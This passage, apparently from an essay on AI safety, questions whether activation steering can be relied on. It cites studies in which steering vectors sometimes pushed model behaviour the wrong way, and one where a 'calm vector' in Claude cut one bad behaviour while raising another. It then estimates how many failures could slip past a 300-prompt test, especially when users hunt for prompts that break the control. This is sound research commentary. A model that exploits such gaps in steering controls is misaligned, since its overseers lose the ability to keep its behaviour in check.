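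**Relying on steering for safety** requires evidence about its worst cases, and there is very little. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering withstood attacks that defeated prompting and fine-tuning. But their own vectors and those of Braun and colleagues often shifted the model's behaviour on individual questions in the wrong direction, and the calm vector in Claude reduced one kind of bad behaviour while increasing another. Even if a vector works on all 300 independent test prompts, the true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a system that answers a million similar prompts a day would fail about 10,000 times a day, and more often if users search for prompts that make it fail.
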